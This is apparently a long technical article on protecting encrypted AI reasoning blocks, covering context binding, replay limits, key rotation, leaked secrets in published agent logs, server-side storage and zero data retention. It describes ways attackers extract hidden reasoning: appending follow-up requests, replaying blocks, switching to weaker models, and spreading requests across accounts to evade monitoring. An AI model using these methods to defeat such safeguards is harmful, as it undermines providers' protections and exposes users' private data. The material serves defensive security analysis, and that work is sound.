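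Hashing the visible conversation solves much of this problem. A block's associated data can include a hash of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and every earlier message. The server can recalculate this hash from the request alone, so it needs no session identifier or storage. A client could still swap blocks between two conversations that are identical up to that point, but this does little harm because it is much like forking a single conversation. An attacker could also replay an old conversation, but only word for word.

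If a reasoning block is tied to the messages before it, even a harmless edit to an earlier message makes the later blocks invalid. Panfilov and colleagues warn that providers might have to redesign compaction and model switching. Tying blocks to a session identifier causes developers fewer problems but is much easier to bypass.

Neither version can prevent a client from adding a message at the end, since that is how every conversation continues. The new message can ask the model to reveal its earlier reasoning. The user, session and history are all correct, so whether the reasoning leaks depends on whether the model refuses.

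### Accepting a block only once

The problem with non-replayability, as the last column of the table shows, is that legitimate clients may need to send the same block more than once. In the taxi example, a stateless client sends the first block along with the flight data and again after booking the taxi. If the server never accepted a block twice, the third request would fail. The rule would also prevent forks, which Panfilov and colleagues say their scheme supports. And if a connection broke after the server had marked the blocks as used, the client could not repeat the request.

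The provider could change the rule so that the client never needs to send the same block twice. With each answer, the server could return all the reasoning so far in a newly encrypted package and cancel the previous one. The provider would then have to keep a list of cancelled packages. If it cancelled a billion packages a day and stored 32 bytes for each, the list would grow by 32 gigabytes a day, or about a terabyte a month. That much data is easy to store, but it would be difficult to make every data centre check the same up-to-date list before starting the model.

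TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, has a similar problem. In TLS 1.3, a client that has connected before can send data with its first message, without waiting for the server to reply. An attacker who intercepts this early data can send a copy to the server. Rescorla's July 2026 edition of the standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, states that TLS has no built-in protection against such replays, and that servers must share state to guarantee that they accept early data at most once.

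The standard describes two ways to stop replays. A server can keep a database of the tickets that let clients reconnect, and delete each ticket when a client uses it. Or it can record recent opening messages and reject duplicates. In the second method, a time check keeps the list short. The server works out from the ticket when the message should have arrived, and refuses early data if the actual arrival time is too different. Rescorla suggests a window of about ten seconds for clients on the Internet. The time check is not enough by itself, because an attacker could fit billions of replays into the window.

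The standard requires only that each server instance accept the same early data at most once, so an attacker could still replay it once per instance. Clients must therefore send early data only if replaying it would do no harm.

Reasoning blocks are harder to protect in this way. Early data should arrive within seconds, but a developer may resume a conversation after a week, so the provider would have to remember used blocks for much longer. A mistaken rejection also does more harm. A TLS server that refuses early data can complete the normal handshake, which adds one round trip. If an API refuses a genuine reasoning block, the model loses its earlier reasoning and may have to redo it.

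Nor would a perfect once-only rule prevent extraction, because an attacker can ask for the reasoning the first time a block comes back. The rule would only limit the attacker to one attempt. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>*

If *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 5%, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 64%. Limiting repeated attempts would have made a difference with GPT-5.6 Luna, which needed several, but little with Haiku 4.5, for which a single fixed request was enough.

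A provider can get most of this benefit without keeping an exact list of used blocks. Panfilov and colleagues suggest flagging accounts that quickly submit the same block in many different sessions or cause an unusual number of decryption errors. The server still has to store some data for this, but rough counts are enough, and a minute's delay in sharing them between data centres doesn't matter much. The provider can also set the threshold high enough that ordinary retries and forks don't trigger a flag.

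The user check, the model list and the hash of the visible conversation don't require any such memory, since the server needs only its keys and the request. A stateless provider can therefore use most of the context-binding checks, but not the once-only rule. It can use the Merkle tree only if it gives the roots to the client.

### How many blocks one key can protect

All of these checks rely on the encryption itself, and a single global key limits how many blocks a provider should encrypt, depending on the algorithm. Preuß Mattsson's *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* describes AES-GCM as the most widely used authenticated encryption in the world. AES-GCM normally takes a 96-bit (12-byte) nonce, the same length that Green found in Anthropic's blocks.

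NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025), in which the American standards institute asks how it should improve GCM, gives a limit of 2<sup>32</sup> encryptions per key if the nonces are random. The number comes from a rule that Packt's *GCM security*, a textbook section, quotes from the standard. The chance that a nonce repeats under the same key must be no greater than 2<sup>−32</sup>. After *n* = 2<sup>32</sup> blocks, the estimate from earlier gives

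*n² / 2<sup>97</sup> = 2<sup>64</sup> / 2<sup>97</sup> = 2<sup>−33</sup>*

which is just within the rule.

No provider publishes how many reasoning blocks it produces, but one that produced a billion a day would reach the limit of 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.29 billion) encryptions after 4.3 days and would then have to switch to a new key. AWS also gives 2<sup>32</sup> encryptions as an example of when to change keys.

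The chance of a repeated nonce would stay low after the fifth day, reaching only about 1 in 1.2 million if the provider kept the same key for a year. But a repeat could do severe damage. An attacker who held two blocks encrypted with the same key and nonce could calculate GCM's internal authentication key and use it to forge tags. Under a global key, the server would then accept the attacker's altered blocks as genuine for every customer. Preuß Mattsson also argues that GCM with random nonces provides less than 128 bits of security, so the limit is not obviously overcautious.

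Separate keys for each customer would make the limit much easier to respect. The provider doesn't have to store millions of keys, since it can calculate each one from a master key and the account identifier:

*K<sub>user</sub> = KDF(K<sub>master</sub>, user_id)*

KDF stands for key derivation function, which works like a hash function with a secret input. If a million customers shared the billion daily blocks equally, each would use 1,000 a day, and each customer's key would take more than 11,000 years to reach the limit. Real usage is far less even. A customer with 1% of all blocks would reach it in about 14 months, so the provider would still need to change its largest customers' keys periodically.

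Per-customer keys also provide the user check automatically, because the server calculates the key from the login. If one customer's key leaked, other customers' blocks would remain safe. A leak of the master key would put every customer's blocks at risk, so the provider would have to keep it in specially protected hardware and use it as little as possible. This would reduce, but not remove, Green's worry about the reasoning of zero-retention customers.

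Using many keys has a small disadvantage: an attacker who doesn't care whose blocks they read can try to break any of a million keys at once. Usage limits may therefore depend on the number of keys, according to a draft from the IRTF, a research body for Internet protocols. A million targets make a search at most about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times easier. With 256-bit keys, the attacker would still need about 2<sup>236</sup> guesses, which is infeasible.

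Panfilov and colleagues recommend a strong random nonce for every block and want the server to confirm that it is unique before issuing the block. Taken literally, this would require another list shared between all data centres. It would be simpler to give each server its own prefix and a counter, because GCM nonces must be unique but need not be unpredictable. The servers would then have to ensure that they never reused a prefix or restarted the counter after a crash. NIST mentions further options, including schemes that derive a new key along with the nonce, and a version of GCM with larger blocks that might allow 2<sup>64</sup> encryptions.

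Outsiders can't tell whether any provider has this problem, because the providers' ciphers are not public. If OpenAI uses Fernet, the GCM limit does not apply, since Fernet uses a different mode of AES with a 16-byte random value. Anthropic's 12-byte nonces would be a concern if they were random and one AES-GCM key stayed in use for a long time, but the company may already use counters or change its keys often. A provider that changes keys has to decide how long to keep the old ones, because once it deletes a key, nobody can use the blocks encrypted with it.

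## What can be done about reasoning blocks already stored or published?

Context binding protects only the blocks that a provider encrypts after introducing it. Customers already hold many older blocks in session logs, backups and public repositories, and some of those blocks contain secrets that their owners have never seen.

### Why hidden reasoning contains private data

A model often repeats a secret while it works out how to protect it. In one public log that Panfilov and colleagues decoded, a user had pasted an API key into a conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model quoted the key in its hidden reasoning, noted the security problem and decided not to repeat the key in its answer. If the user deleted the message with the key, the reasoning block would still contain a copy.

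The data may also belong to someone other than the user. In another log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through what appear to be a hair salon's accounts, listing clients by name with their treatments and prices.

*Leaky Thoughts* (Tommaso Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), an early study of the problem, tested reasoning models as personal assistants and found that their reasoning frequently contained sensitive user data. When the models reasoned for longer, their answers became more cautious but their reasoning leaked more.

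*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) measured how often a model's reasoning leaks something that its answer withholds. Each model received records for three invented people, including details such as diagnoses and social security numbers, and a rule that the logged-in user could see only their own record. The user then tried to obtain the other records, directly or indirectly. Across eight models from four open families, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer.

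Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which almost never leaked anything in its answers, had the highest figure. A low figure was not always a good sign. Apertus 8B scored 7%, mainly because it usually leaked the data in the answer as well.

Otroshi Shahreza told seven models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning, but this did not significantly reduce these hidden leaks in any of them. In Olmo 3 7B Think, the leak rate rose from 13% to 17%. When asked about a form deadline, which was unrelated to the records, the same model restated other people's records in 32% of its replies, compared with 0% to 7% for the other models.

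Data in old reasoning can also resurface without any decoding. In another test, Otroshi Shahreza removed another person's record from the context after the first reply, leaving it only in the model's earlier reasoning, and then asked a follow-up question. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did.

These were open models, and most of the requests were designed to extract protected data, so the percentages don't measure how often blocks from Claude or GPT contain secrets. But they are a reason for log owners not to use the answer that follows a block to judge whether the block contains secrets.

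### What the public logs contained

Panfilov and colleagues searched real reasoning blocks for secrets. They collected 6,708 agent sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks, of which 237,209 came from GPT models and 78,111 from Claude models. These results don't cover Gemini.

At least one private item was found in 1,028 blocks (0.3%) and 328 sessions (4.9%). The rate per session is higher because sessions averaged 47 blocks, and a session was counted if any of its blocks contained a private item.

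Language models labelled the blocks. Haiku 4.5 flagged 27,165, many of which contained only placeholders or variable names. A second, stricter pass reviewed 6,950 of these and confirmed 1,028. The paper does not explain what happened to the other 20,215. If the second pass had confirmed the same share of them, the total would be about 4,000 blocks, or 1.3%, but the researchers may have sent only the most likely cases to the second pass.

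Other choices raised the count. The second labeller had instructions to count a key even if it was described as expired, and to treat doubtful cases as real. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them, which was responsible but makes the labels hard to recheck.

Some of the sessions were benchmark runs, in which an agent may receive a complete invented identity. These inflate the paper's headline figures of 367 personal details and 182 credentials, as the breakdown of distinct items shows:

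| Kind of data | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Genuine, and found only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| File and repository paths | 281 | 279 | 24 |
| Other technical identifiers | 82 | 72 | 6 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| **Total** | **941** | **704** | **64** |

The 126 credentials from genuine sessions were 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. All nine payment card numbers came from benchmarks.

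File paths make up 40% of the genuine items, although the second labeller was told not to count them. This is probably because it judged some values in groups and kept the whole group if one value was real. Without the paths, 425 items remain, 40 of which appeared only in the reasoning.

No reader of the visible chat could have found the 64 items in the last column. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the users removed them before publishing, or that the model brought them in from its memory. These items are also the least certain, because the decoding model may have made mistakes and there was no visible copy to check them against.

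The other 640 items also appeared in the visible text, so decoding the blocks did not newly expose them. But cleaning up the text would not have solved the problem, because even if every user had done so, all 62 API keys would still have been in the blocks.

### Retiring the old keys

The owner of a log can delete it, but not the copies that other people have made. A provider can make the blocks in every copy useless, because only its servers can decrypt them. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers switch to new keys and refuse any block encrypted under an old one. They call this the only retroactive remedy, because the old blocks don't identify a user or session that a server could check.

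Some of OpenAI's older blocks seem to contain an organisation identifier, and a provider can also stop its weaker models from accepting old blocks. Neither measure removes the key, however. If an attacker finds another gap, as Xint did with compaction, the old blocks may become readable again. And if the provider uses a single global key, as *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* suggests, anyone who stole it could read them all. The provider can prevent the first attack by refusing old blocks, but it can prevent the second only by deleting the key, which is irreversible. Neither step helps if someone has already extracted the secrets.

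Once the key is gone, customers can no longer resume old sessions with the reasoning intact. Suppose a company has paused an agent until a manager gives approval. The client can strip the blocks and continue from the visible messages, but the model loses its record of what it tried and ruled out. If the agent stopped in the middle of a tool call, it may have to start that turn again. Researchers also publish long agent runs so that others can continue them without paying for the early stages, and those runs would lose their reasoning too.

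Regular key changes would make this less abrupt. If a provider encrypts new blocks with each key for *U* days and accepts them for another *G* days, then

*lifetime of a block = between G and U + G days*

With *U* = 30 and *G* = 60, every block would expire after 60 to 90 days. Customers could plan around that, and a leaked block would not remain a risk for years. If OpenAI still uses Fernet, it could also reject blocks by age, since each one contains a timestamp that the client can't alter. Rejecting old blocks would not protect them from someone with a stolen key.

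None of the three providers appears to have announced that it has retired its old keys. Neither the Snyk summary by Panfilov and colleagues nor OpenAI's September statement about its repairs mentions retiring keys. Customers can test whether their own old blocks still work, but if the server rejects them, that does not prove that the provider has deleted the key.

### Giving customers time to move

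To soften the change, Panfilov and colleagues propose a limited period in which the API accepts both old and new blocks. This protects paused agents and gives developers time to update their software. With a 90-day period, a customer could resume an agent after a month, but an attacker could also keep trying to read old blocks from published logs until the period ends. The provider can reduce this risk by issuing only new-format blocks from the first day and letting old ones work only with the model that produced them. Customers would then be unable to switch models mid-task.

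For companies that may need their archives for longer, Panfilov and colleagues suggest a service that re-signs old blocks. The customer submits a stored transcript, and the provider checks that the account owned the original session. It then decrypts the blocks with the old key and encrypts them again in the new format, tied to that account. The customer can resume the session after the old key is gone.

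The provider would have difficulty checking who owns the old blocks. According to the researchers, the blocks don't record who created them, and the paper doesn't explain how else the provider would find out. If the check is weak, a stranger could submit someone else's published log and receive blocks tied to the stranger's own account, which would defeat the protection the service was meant to support.

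A provider might be able to use billing records to check whether the account had paid for requests with the same models and the same numbers of reasoning tokens, in the same order. A hundred matches in a row could hardly be a coincidence, although a single match could be. The check would work only if the provider had kept detailed enough records, and customers who had used a reseller's account would probably fail it.

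Re-signing also ends the practice of continuing another person's run. Even if the owner agrees, the new blocks work only for the owner's account.

### Revoking blocks and flagging accounts

A provider that knows a particular block has leaked can revoke only that block. The server keeps a list of revoked blocks and checks each incoming block against it. At 32 bytes per entry, a list of all 315,320 blocks from the public-log scan would take up only about 10 megabytes. Each entry should identify the encrypted data itself, for example by its authentication tag, because a client can encode the same data as text in slightly different ways.

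The owner of a revoked block can no longer resume the session it came from with the reasoning intact. If the provider uses a hash chain, later blocks in that session may stop working as well. Panfilov and colleagues say revocation would be nearly invisible to users, which is true for most users.

Revocation's main weakness is that the provider has to know about the leak. Panfilov and colleagues gave the providers preliminary results from their scan, but they did not search every public dataset, and nobody can scan logs that attackers have copied privately.

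Monitoring can reveal some of these cases. Panfilov and colleagues suggest flagging accounts that submit the same block in many sessions. This would catch an attacker who needs repeated attempts, but not one who submits each block from a collection of public logs only once. To detect the second kind of attacker, the provider would have to look for accounts that send many blocks they never received, which again requires a record of who received each block.

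Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts. In the campaign that OpenAI detected in July, users averaged no more than about four requests each, so a per-account limit would hardly have affected them. Counting how many accounts submit the same block would work better, but only if the accounts shared blocks.

Flagging an account doesn't by itself stop legitimate use, but suspending it automatically could. A developer might start fifty branches from the same point in a conversation to compare the results, or run a saved conversation as a test after every software update. Both would send the same block in many sessions. A provider could slow such an account down or ask for an explanation before blocking it. Customers with zero data retention would also need to know whether the provider keeps fingerprints of their blocks to detect this reuse, and for how long.

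### What owners of logs can do

Owners can act without waiting for the providers. Panfilov and colleagues advise anyone who publishes agent sessions to remove all reasoning blocks first if the agent had access to private information. Removing them every time is simpler, since the owner can't check what they contain. Panfilov and colleagues also warn against keeping raw transcripts in shared workspaces or version control, even after someone has cleaned the visible text.

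A script can do most of the cleanup by deleting the `encrypted_content`, `signature` and `thoughtSignature` fields, along with any `redacted_thinking` blocks. It should also delete encrypted compaction items, which have contained hidden reasoning in the past. The published log remains readable, but nobody can use it to resume the session with the original reasoning. An owner who may need to do that can keep a complete copy in restricted storage.

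Deleting a public log that contains reasoning blocks is worthwhile but not sufficient, because others may have copied it and version control keeps old versions. In *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, an article for the Japanese technology site ASCII, Raymond (2026) advises developers to check whether their published logs contained keys or passwords and to change them if necessary. Checking only the visible text would miss secrets that are only in the blocks. It is safer to replace every credential the agent could have seen during the session, including those in configuration files it opened. This works even if someone has already decoded the blocks, because the old credentials are no longer valid.

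Names, addresses and medical details can't be replaced this way, so the best protection is to keep them out of the agent's context, for instance by giving it customer numbers instead of names.

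## Would keeping the reasoning on the server be safer?

If the provider had never sent them the reasoning, log owners would have nothing to clean up. With stateful storage, the default in OpenAI's Responses API, the client gets only a short string that identifies the stored response and contains none of it.

### One conversation with stored responses

The taxi example still takes three requests. After the first, OpenAI stores the input, the model's reasoning and its call to the flight function, and returns the call with an identifier for the stored response. In the second request, the client puts that identifier in the `previous_response_id` field and adds only the flight data. The server places the stored contents before the new data and runs the model, which can then read its earlier reasoning. The server stores the result as a second response, linked to the first. In the third request,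 the client sends the second response's identifier, and the server follows the links back to the first response.

The client can fork the conversation by naming the first response again and sending different flight data, but it can't rewrite what the server has stored. Because the server recorded the order of the reasoning itself, it doesn't need a hash chain to verify that order. The client still controls some of the context. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, top-level instructions apply only to the request that contains them, so the client can give the model new ones each time.

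A client that sets `store` to false gets encrypted blocks instead.

| | Stored responses | Encrypted blocks |
|---|---|---|
| What the client sends next | The last identifier and the new input | The whole history, including the blocks, and the new input |
| Where the reasoning is between requests | On OpenAI's servers | On the client's disk |
| How long the client can continue | At least 30 days, or until deletion if the response belongs to a Conversation object | As long as the client has the blocks and OpenAI accepts them |
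| Price of earlier input | OpenAI bills it again | OpenAI bills it again |
| Zero data retention | Not available | Available |

A Conversation object is a longer-lived record that a client can use across sessions and devices. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, also keeps stored responses for 30 days. It documents no setting to change that period, but customers can delete a response earlier.

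OpenAI doesn't let customers get an encrypted copy of reasoning that is stored on its server. In the forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer asked the API for the encrypted reasoning from a stored response and got an error. The developer complained that this prevented them from moving a conversation to another project or continuing it after 30 days. The restriction makes sense, though, because storing the reasoning on the server would offer little protection if the client could fetch an encrypted copy at any time.

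Anthropic leaves the encrypted blocks with its API users. Its servers can shorten a conversation, but they work on the history that the client sends. Google offers both approaches. Its Interactions API, introduced in late 2025, can continue a conversation stored on Google's servers when given its identifier, while developers who use thought signatures keep the history themselves.

### What server-side storage prevents

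With stored responses, a published log contains identifiers instead of reasoning. A stranger who downloads it has nothing to decode, and an attacker can't plant a block in it. If a user deletes a password from the visible text before publishing the log, no encrypted copy remains in the file.

These benefits depend on the server checking, at every lookup, that the stored response belongs to the account making the request. If the server accepted an identifier from anyone, a stranger could copy one from a log and continue the conversation, much as Matthew Green did with encrypted blocks. Omitting this check is a common mistake that web developers call an insecure direct object reference.

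Long random identifiers are a useful second line of defence. If an identifier contains 128 random bits and the provider stores 30 billion responses, a guess has about one chance in 10<sup>28</sup> of matching any of them. OpenAI's identifiers are only partly random. In an example from its 2025 guide, the identifier has 48 hexadecimal digits after the prefix, and the first eight encode the time of the request. This does no harm as long as enough of the other digits are unpredictable. But randomness can't protect an identifier that its owner has published, so the server still has to check the account.

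An application that serves many people through one API account also needs its own check. If it lets users submit response identifiers, one user could continue another's conversation. The application is safer if it keeps the identifiers on its own server and looks them up from the user's login.

Keeping the reasoning on the server makes a stolen API key more dangerous. Customers can retrieve stored responses through the API, so a thief with the key and the identifiers could read the visible parts of old conversations and continue them. With encrypted blocks, the thief would also need the customer's files.

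Server-side storage protects much less against distillation. A customer can continue their own stored conversation and ask the model to repeat its reasoning, which the server has supplied to it. The weaker-model problem also remains if the client can name a stored response from a strong model and choose a weak model to continue it. A provider therefore needs the same list of permitted models as with encrypted blocks. OpenAI, for example, removes earlier reasoning when a client switches to another model family or to a less capable model.

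OpenAI's stored responses protect the customers who use them from leaks through their own logs. But if storage is optional, a distiller can turn it off and collect encrypted blocks. To protect its reasoning from customers, OpenAI would have to stop issuing the blocks to any customer, including those with zero data retention.

### How much storage would it take?

Panfilov and colleagues give the overhead of server-side storage as a reason for leaving the reasoning with the client. The disk space itself is cheap. Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day, each request produces 12,000 tokens of reasoning, and each token takes up four bytes:

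*12,000 × 4 bytes = 48 kilobytes per request*

*48 kilobytes × 1 billion requests × 30 days = 1.44 petabytes*

Keeping three copies would take 4.32 petabytes of storage. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, that would cost the provider about $86,000 a month, or about $0.000003 per response. The estimated price of decoding a block of this length with Haiku 4.5 was about $0.07, roughly 25,000 times the storage cost per response.

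The 12,000-token figure is probably an overestimate, since many requests need only a few hundred. However, OpenAI's stored responses also include the visible conversation, and an agent may read far more text from files and tool results than it writes as reasoning. If the visible part were five times as long as the reasoning, the bill would be about $520,000 a month, which is still small for a company with a billion requests a day.

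A provider could also store only the reasoning and let the client resend the visible messages. OpenAI's 2025 guide describes a version of this, in which the client includes the identifiers of earlier reasoning items in its next request. The server then has less to store, but it has to check that the visible messages are the ones that originally surrounded the reasoning.

### Availability, deletion and breaches

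Running the store is the harder part. A client sends an encrypted block with its request, so any data centre that has the right key can use it. But a stored response has to be available wherever the next request arrives, and that request may come less than a second later if the client is returning the result of a quick tool call. The provider can copy each response to several regions before it answers, which adds delay, or send every request in a conversation to the same region, which makes the conversation depend on that region staying online.

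When a client keeps a connection open, OpenAI holds recent responses in memory on that connection to reduce lookup time. If the server can't find a response there or in storage, the client has to start again with the full history, so a careful developer still keeps a copy of the visible conversation.

Customers may also need their data to stay in a particular country. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose among ten storage regions. In seven of them, it doesn't promise to run the model in the same region, and it may temporarily store data elsewhere while processing a request. Eligible models released since 5 March 2026 cost 10% more with this option. A client that keeps encrypted blocks can choose where to store them, but the provider still has to decrypt them wherever the model runs.

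The clearest advantage of server storage is deletion, because a provider can delete a stored response from all its own systems, including replicas and backups. One way to do this is to encrypt each conversation with its own key and delete the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once. The provider also needs a rule for forks, since several later responses may depend on the one the customer wants to remove.

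The provider may not always be free to delete stored reasoning. In its reply to The New York Times' demands for user data, OpenAI said it removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. A court can order a company to preserve stored reasoning, a risk the company avoids if it never keeps the reasoning.

A central store is also an attractive target. At present, someone who steals a provider's block-encryption key still has to find the blocks, which are scattered across customers' computers. If the provider stores everything, an attacker might find the reasoning and visible conversations of all its customers in one database. Using a separate key for each customer, and keeping the keys in a separate system, would limit the damage from a stolen database, but would help less if the attacker controlled a server allowed to request the keys. The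 provider could also limit how many old conversations a server may open in a given time, so that an attempt to read millions of them quickly would fail or at least raise an alarm.

Keeping the reasoning on the server is probably a good trade-off for most customers. A large provider can protect a database better than thousands of developers can protect their log files, and developers have already published hundreds of thousands of reasoning blocks. But a single failure at the provider would affect far more people than one developer's careless upload.

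### The conflict with zero data retention

Customers with zero data retention can't make that exchange, because their contracts rule out storage. To move everyone to server-side storage, a provider would have to change those contracts or offer these customers models that start each request without the reasoning from earlier ones.

Providers have recently begun to question zero retention for a different reason. Some misuse is visible only across several requests, and a provider that doesn't retain them can't connect them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that individually look like ordinary research but could together reveal an attempted cyberattack.

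Anthropic decided to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company expected the decision to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic later said it would soften the requirement for companies with zero data retention. If a provider already keeps a customer's conversations for 30 days, storing the reasoning too would be a much smaller step.

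OpenAI proposed a compromise in August 2026, called Private Safety Processing. It lets automated systems examine related requests together, while OpenAI's staff cannot read them. OpenAI described two versions:

- In the version for zero data retention, the prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls.
- In a second version, then still in development, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys.

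In both versions, the automated system sends OpenAI an alert with the type and severity of the suspected misuse, but none of the content. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate using its own records. If the customer appeals, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant material. The existing exception for images that may show child sexual abuse still applies.

The software that checks the content has to process it unencrypted for a moment, just as the model does. The promise that no employee can read it therefore depends on how OpenAI runs that software and who can change it. Customer-held keys protect the stored copy, but they can't be used to verify that the software sends out only the alert.

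By November, OpenAI's documentation listed three arrangements. Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing uses customer-controlled storage, as in the preview. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes the content from human review unless the law requires such review. This description doesn't specify who holds the keys, and the legal exception seems to conflict with the August promise that OpenAI's staff could not read the content. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and people may review it.

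OpenAI also reserves the right to make certain models ineligible for zero data retention for certain customers, after notifying them in writing. Zero retention is therefore a less permanent reason to store reasoning on the client than it seemed when providers designed their encrypted blocks.

Private Safety Processing is a monitoring system, and OpenAI has not presented it as a place to keep hidden reasoning between requests. If it were used that way, a customer who held the only key to the hidden reasoning could read it after obtaining the encrypted data. A customer can safely hold the keys to its own prompts and answers because it has already seen them.

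The provider could solve this by encrypting the reasoning twice, first with its own key and then with the customer's:

*stored data = Encrypt(K<sub>customer</sub>, Encrypt(K<sub>provider</sub>, reasoning))*

Neither the provider nor the customer could then read the stored reasoning on its own. The customer would release its key for each request and could destroy the key to make all its stored reasoning unreadable. Customers would still have to accept this as compatible with zero retention, since the provider would be keeping their data.

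### Deleting the reasoning after each turn

The provider could avoid long-term storage by using ephemeral reasoning, which is kept only until the model finishes its turn. In the taxi example, the model would have its reasoning while it checked the flight and booked the taxi, but lose it after replying to the user.

Models used to work roughly this way. In 2025, Anthropic's API automatically removed earlier thinking from the model's context to leave more room for the conversation, according to the company's *Understanding the context window*. OpenAI did the same and said it had trained its models to give their best answers without reasoning from previous turns. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the newer Opus models, Sonnet models from 4.6 onward, Haiku models from 5.5 onward, and the Fable and Mythos models now keep the thinking from all turns.

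Removing reasoning from the model's context does not delete it, though. A client can tell OpenAI's API to use only reasoning from the current turn, but the older blocks remain in the client's history. If the client changes the setting in a later request, a compatible model can read them again. To prevent this, the provider has to make the old blocks unusable.

It could do this with a separate random key for each turn. The client would hold the encrypted block, while the server would hold only the key and delete it when the next user message arrived. Every copy of the block would then be useless, including any in a published log. At 32 bytes per key, a billion turns a day would add only 32 gigabytes of keys, and the provider would delete most of them within hours. A key contains nothing the customer wrote, so storing it might be acceptable under zero data retention if the contract allowed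 it.

The server would also need a time limit for conversations that never receive another message. With a one-day limit, an agent waiting a week for a manager's approval would lose its reasoning mid-task, but with a one-month limit, many blocks from abandoned conversations would remain readable for weeks after someone published them.

Ephemeral reasoning would also make extraction through the model harder, because a model can't repeat text it no longer receives. However, the customer could still try during the turn, when the text has to be in the model's context. And once the provider has deleted the reasoning, investigators can't consult it to find out why an agent did something harmful.

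### What the model loses without its reasoning

The best-known measurement gives little reason to reject ephemeral reasoning. OpenAI reported a 3% gain on SWE-bench from passing reasoning back during tool calls, and a design that keeps the reasoning until the end of the turn should preserve all of that gain.

The change of default suggests that keeping reasoning across turns is more valuable for current models. OpenAI's guide says this gives the model continuity but cites no benchmark result. The benefit probably varies with the task. Discarding earlier reasoning would make almost no difference to a user who asks a series of unrelated questions, but it could matter a lot to a programmer who comments every few minutes on the same bug.

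The effect on cost depends on prompt caching, in which the server keeps its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them in the next request, up to the first difference between the two prompts. According to Anthropic, the cache stays usable when a client keeps the thinking blocks in place. If the client clears them, the server has to process everything after that point again.

In OpenAI's tests from 2025, switching from the older Completions API to the Responses API raised the share of input that came from the cache from 40% to 80%. Cached input for o4-mini cost 75% less than other input. For the same amount of input, the average price therefore fell from 70% to 40% of the full price:

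*before: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70*

*after: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40*

This is a saving of 43%, but OpenAI gives no details of the workload, and other differences between the two APIs it compares may have contributed. OpenAI also says that better caching reduces latency but gives no figure. The result doesn't favour server-side storage over encrypted blocks, because a client that returns its blocks unchanged and in order gives the model the same text and should get the same benefit from the cache.

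A client that sends encrypted blocks does have to upload more data. Suppose an agent has made 100 requests, each with 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The blocks contain about 800 kilobytes of text, or a little over a megabyte once encoded for transmission. Sending them over a 50-megabit connection takes about a fifth of a second. The delay is noticeable over hundreds of requests but short compared with the time the model takes to generate its answer.

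Keeping the reasoning also has a price, since the model has to read it again in every request. Let *R* be the number of reasoning tokens that the provider could delete at the end of a turn, and *V* the number of visible tokens that come after the first of them. With o4-mini's discount, deletion costs an extra 0.75*V* in the next request, because the server has to process those visible tokens afresh. It then saves 0.25*R* in that request and in each one after it. Deletion becomes cheaper after

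*n = 0.75V / 0.25R = 3V / R requests*

If a turn contains 30,000 visible tokens and 10,000 reasoning tokens, the provider breaks even on deleting the reasoning after nine requests. An agent can make nine requests in a minute or two, so deletion could save money over a long task, provided the model doesn't have to redo the reasoning.

If the user takes a long break, however, deleting the reasoning saves money from the first request after it. The cache will usually have expired, so the server has to process the whole prompt again whether or not the reasoning is kept. Microsoft says that caches on Azure typically expire after five to ten minutes without activity, unless the customer has extended them.

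## What do limits on reusing reasoning break for developers?

Caching and context binding both work best when a client sends its history back unchanged, but many programs don't. Developers edit earlier messages, compact long conversations, fork them, switch models midway, spread requests over several accounts or regions, and resume runs that other people have shared. Depending on the provider's checks, any of these can now make the model lose its earlier reasoning. Anthropic has published detailed rules, under the name preserved thinking, so its API is the clearest example of what breaks.

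### Editing the history

Some programs put the current time in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of each request. Others add a reminder after every tool result and delete it from the next request so reminders don't pile up. Both practices change text that comes before reasoning the model has already written.

Under preserved thinking, the API accepts a reasoning block only if the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages are the same as when the model wrote the block. If the client changes any of them, every later block becomes invalid and the API rejects the request, even if the client sends it again.

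This applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities and is for organisations that Anthropic has verified. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because most distillation-related abuse comes from them. Customers with older accounts can opt in.

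The client may still add messages at the end, change settings such as the maximum answer length, or remove reasoning blocks from the start of the history. But if a link to the latest screenshot returns a new picture, the reasoning after it becomes invalid even though the client sent the same text, because Anthropic checks the content behind the link.

Most of the replacements work by adding a message where the program used to rewrite one:

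| Old habit | Replacement | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
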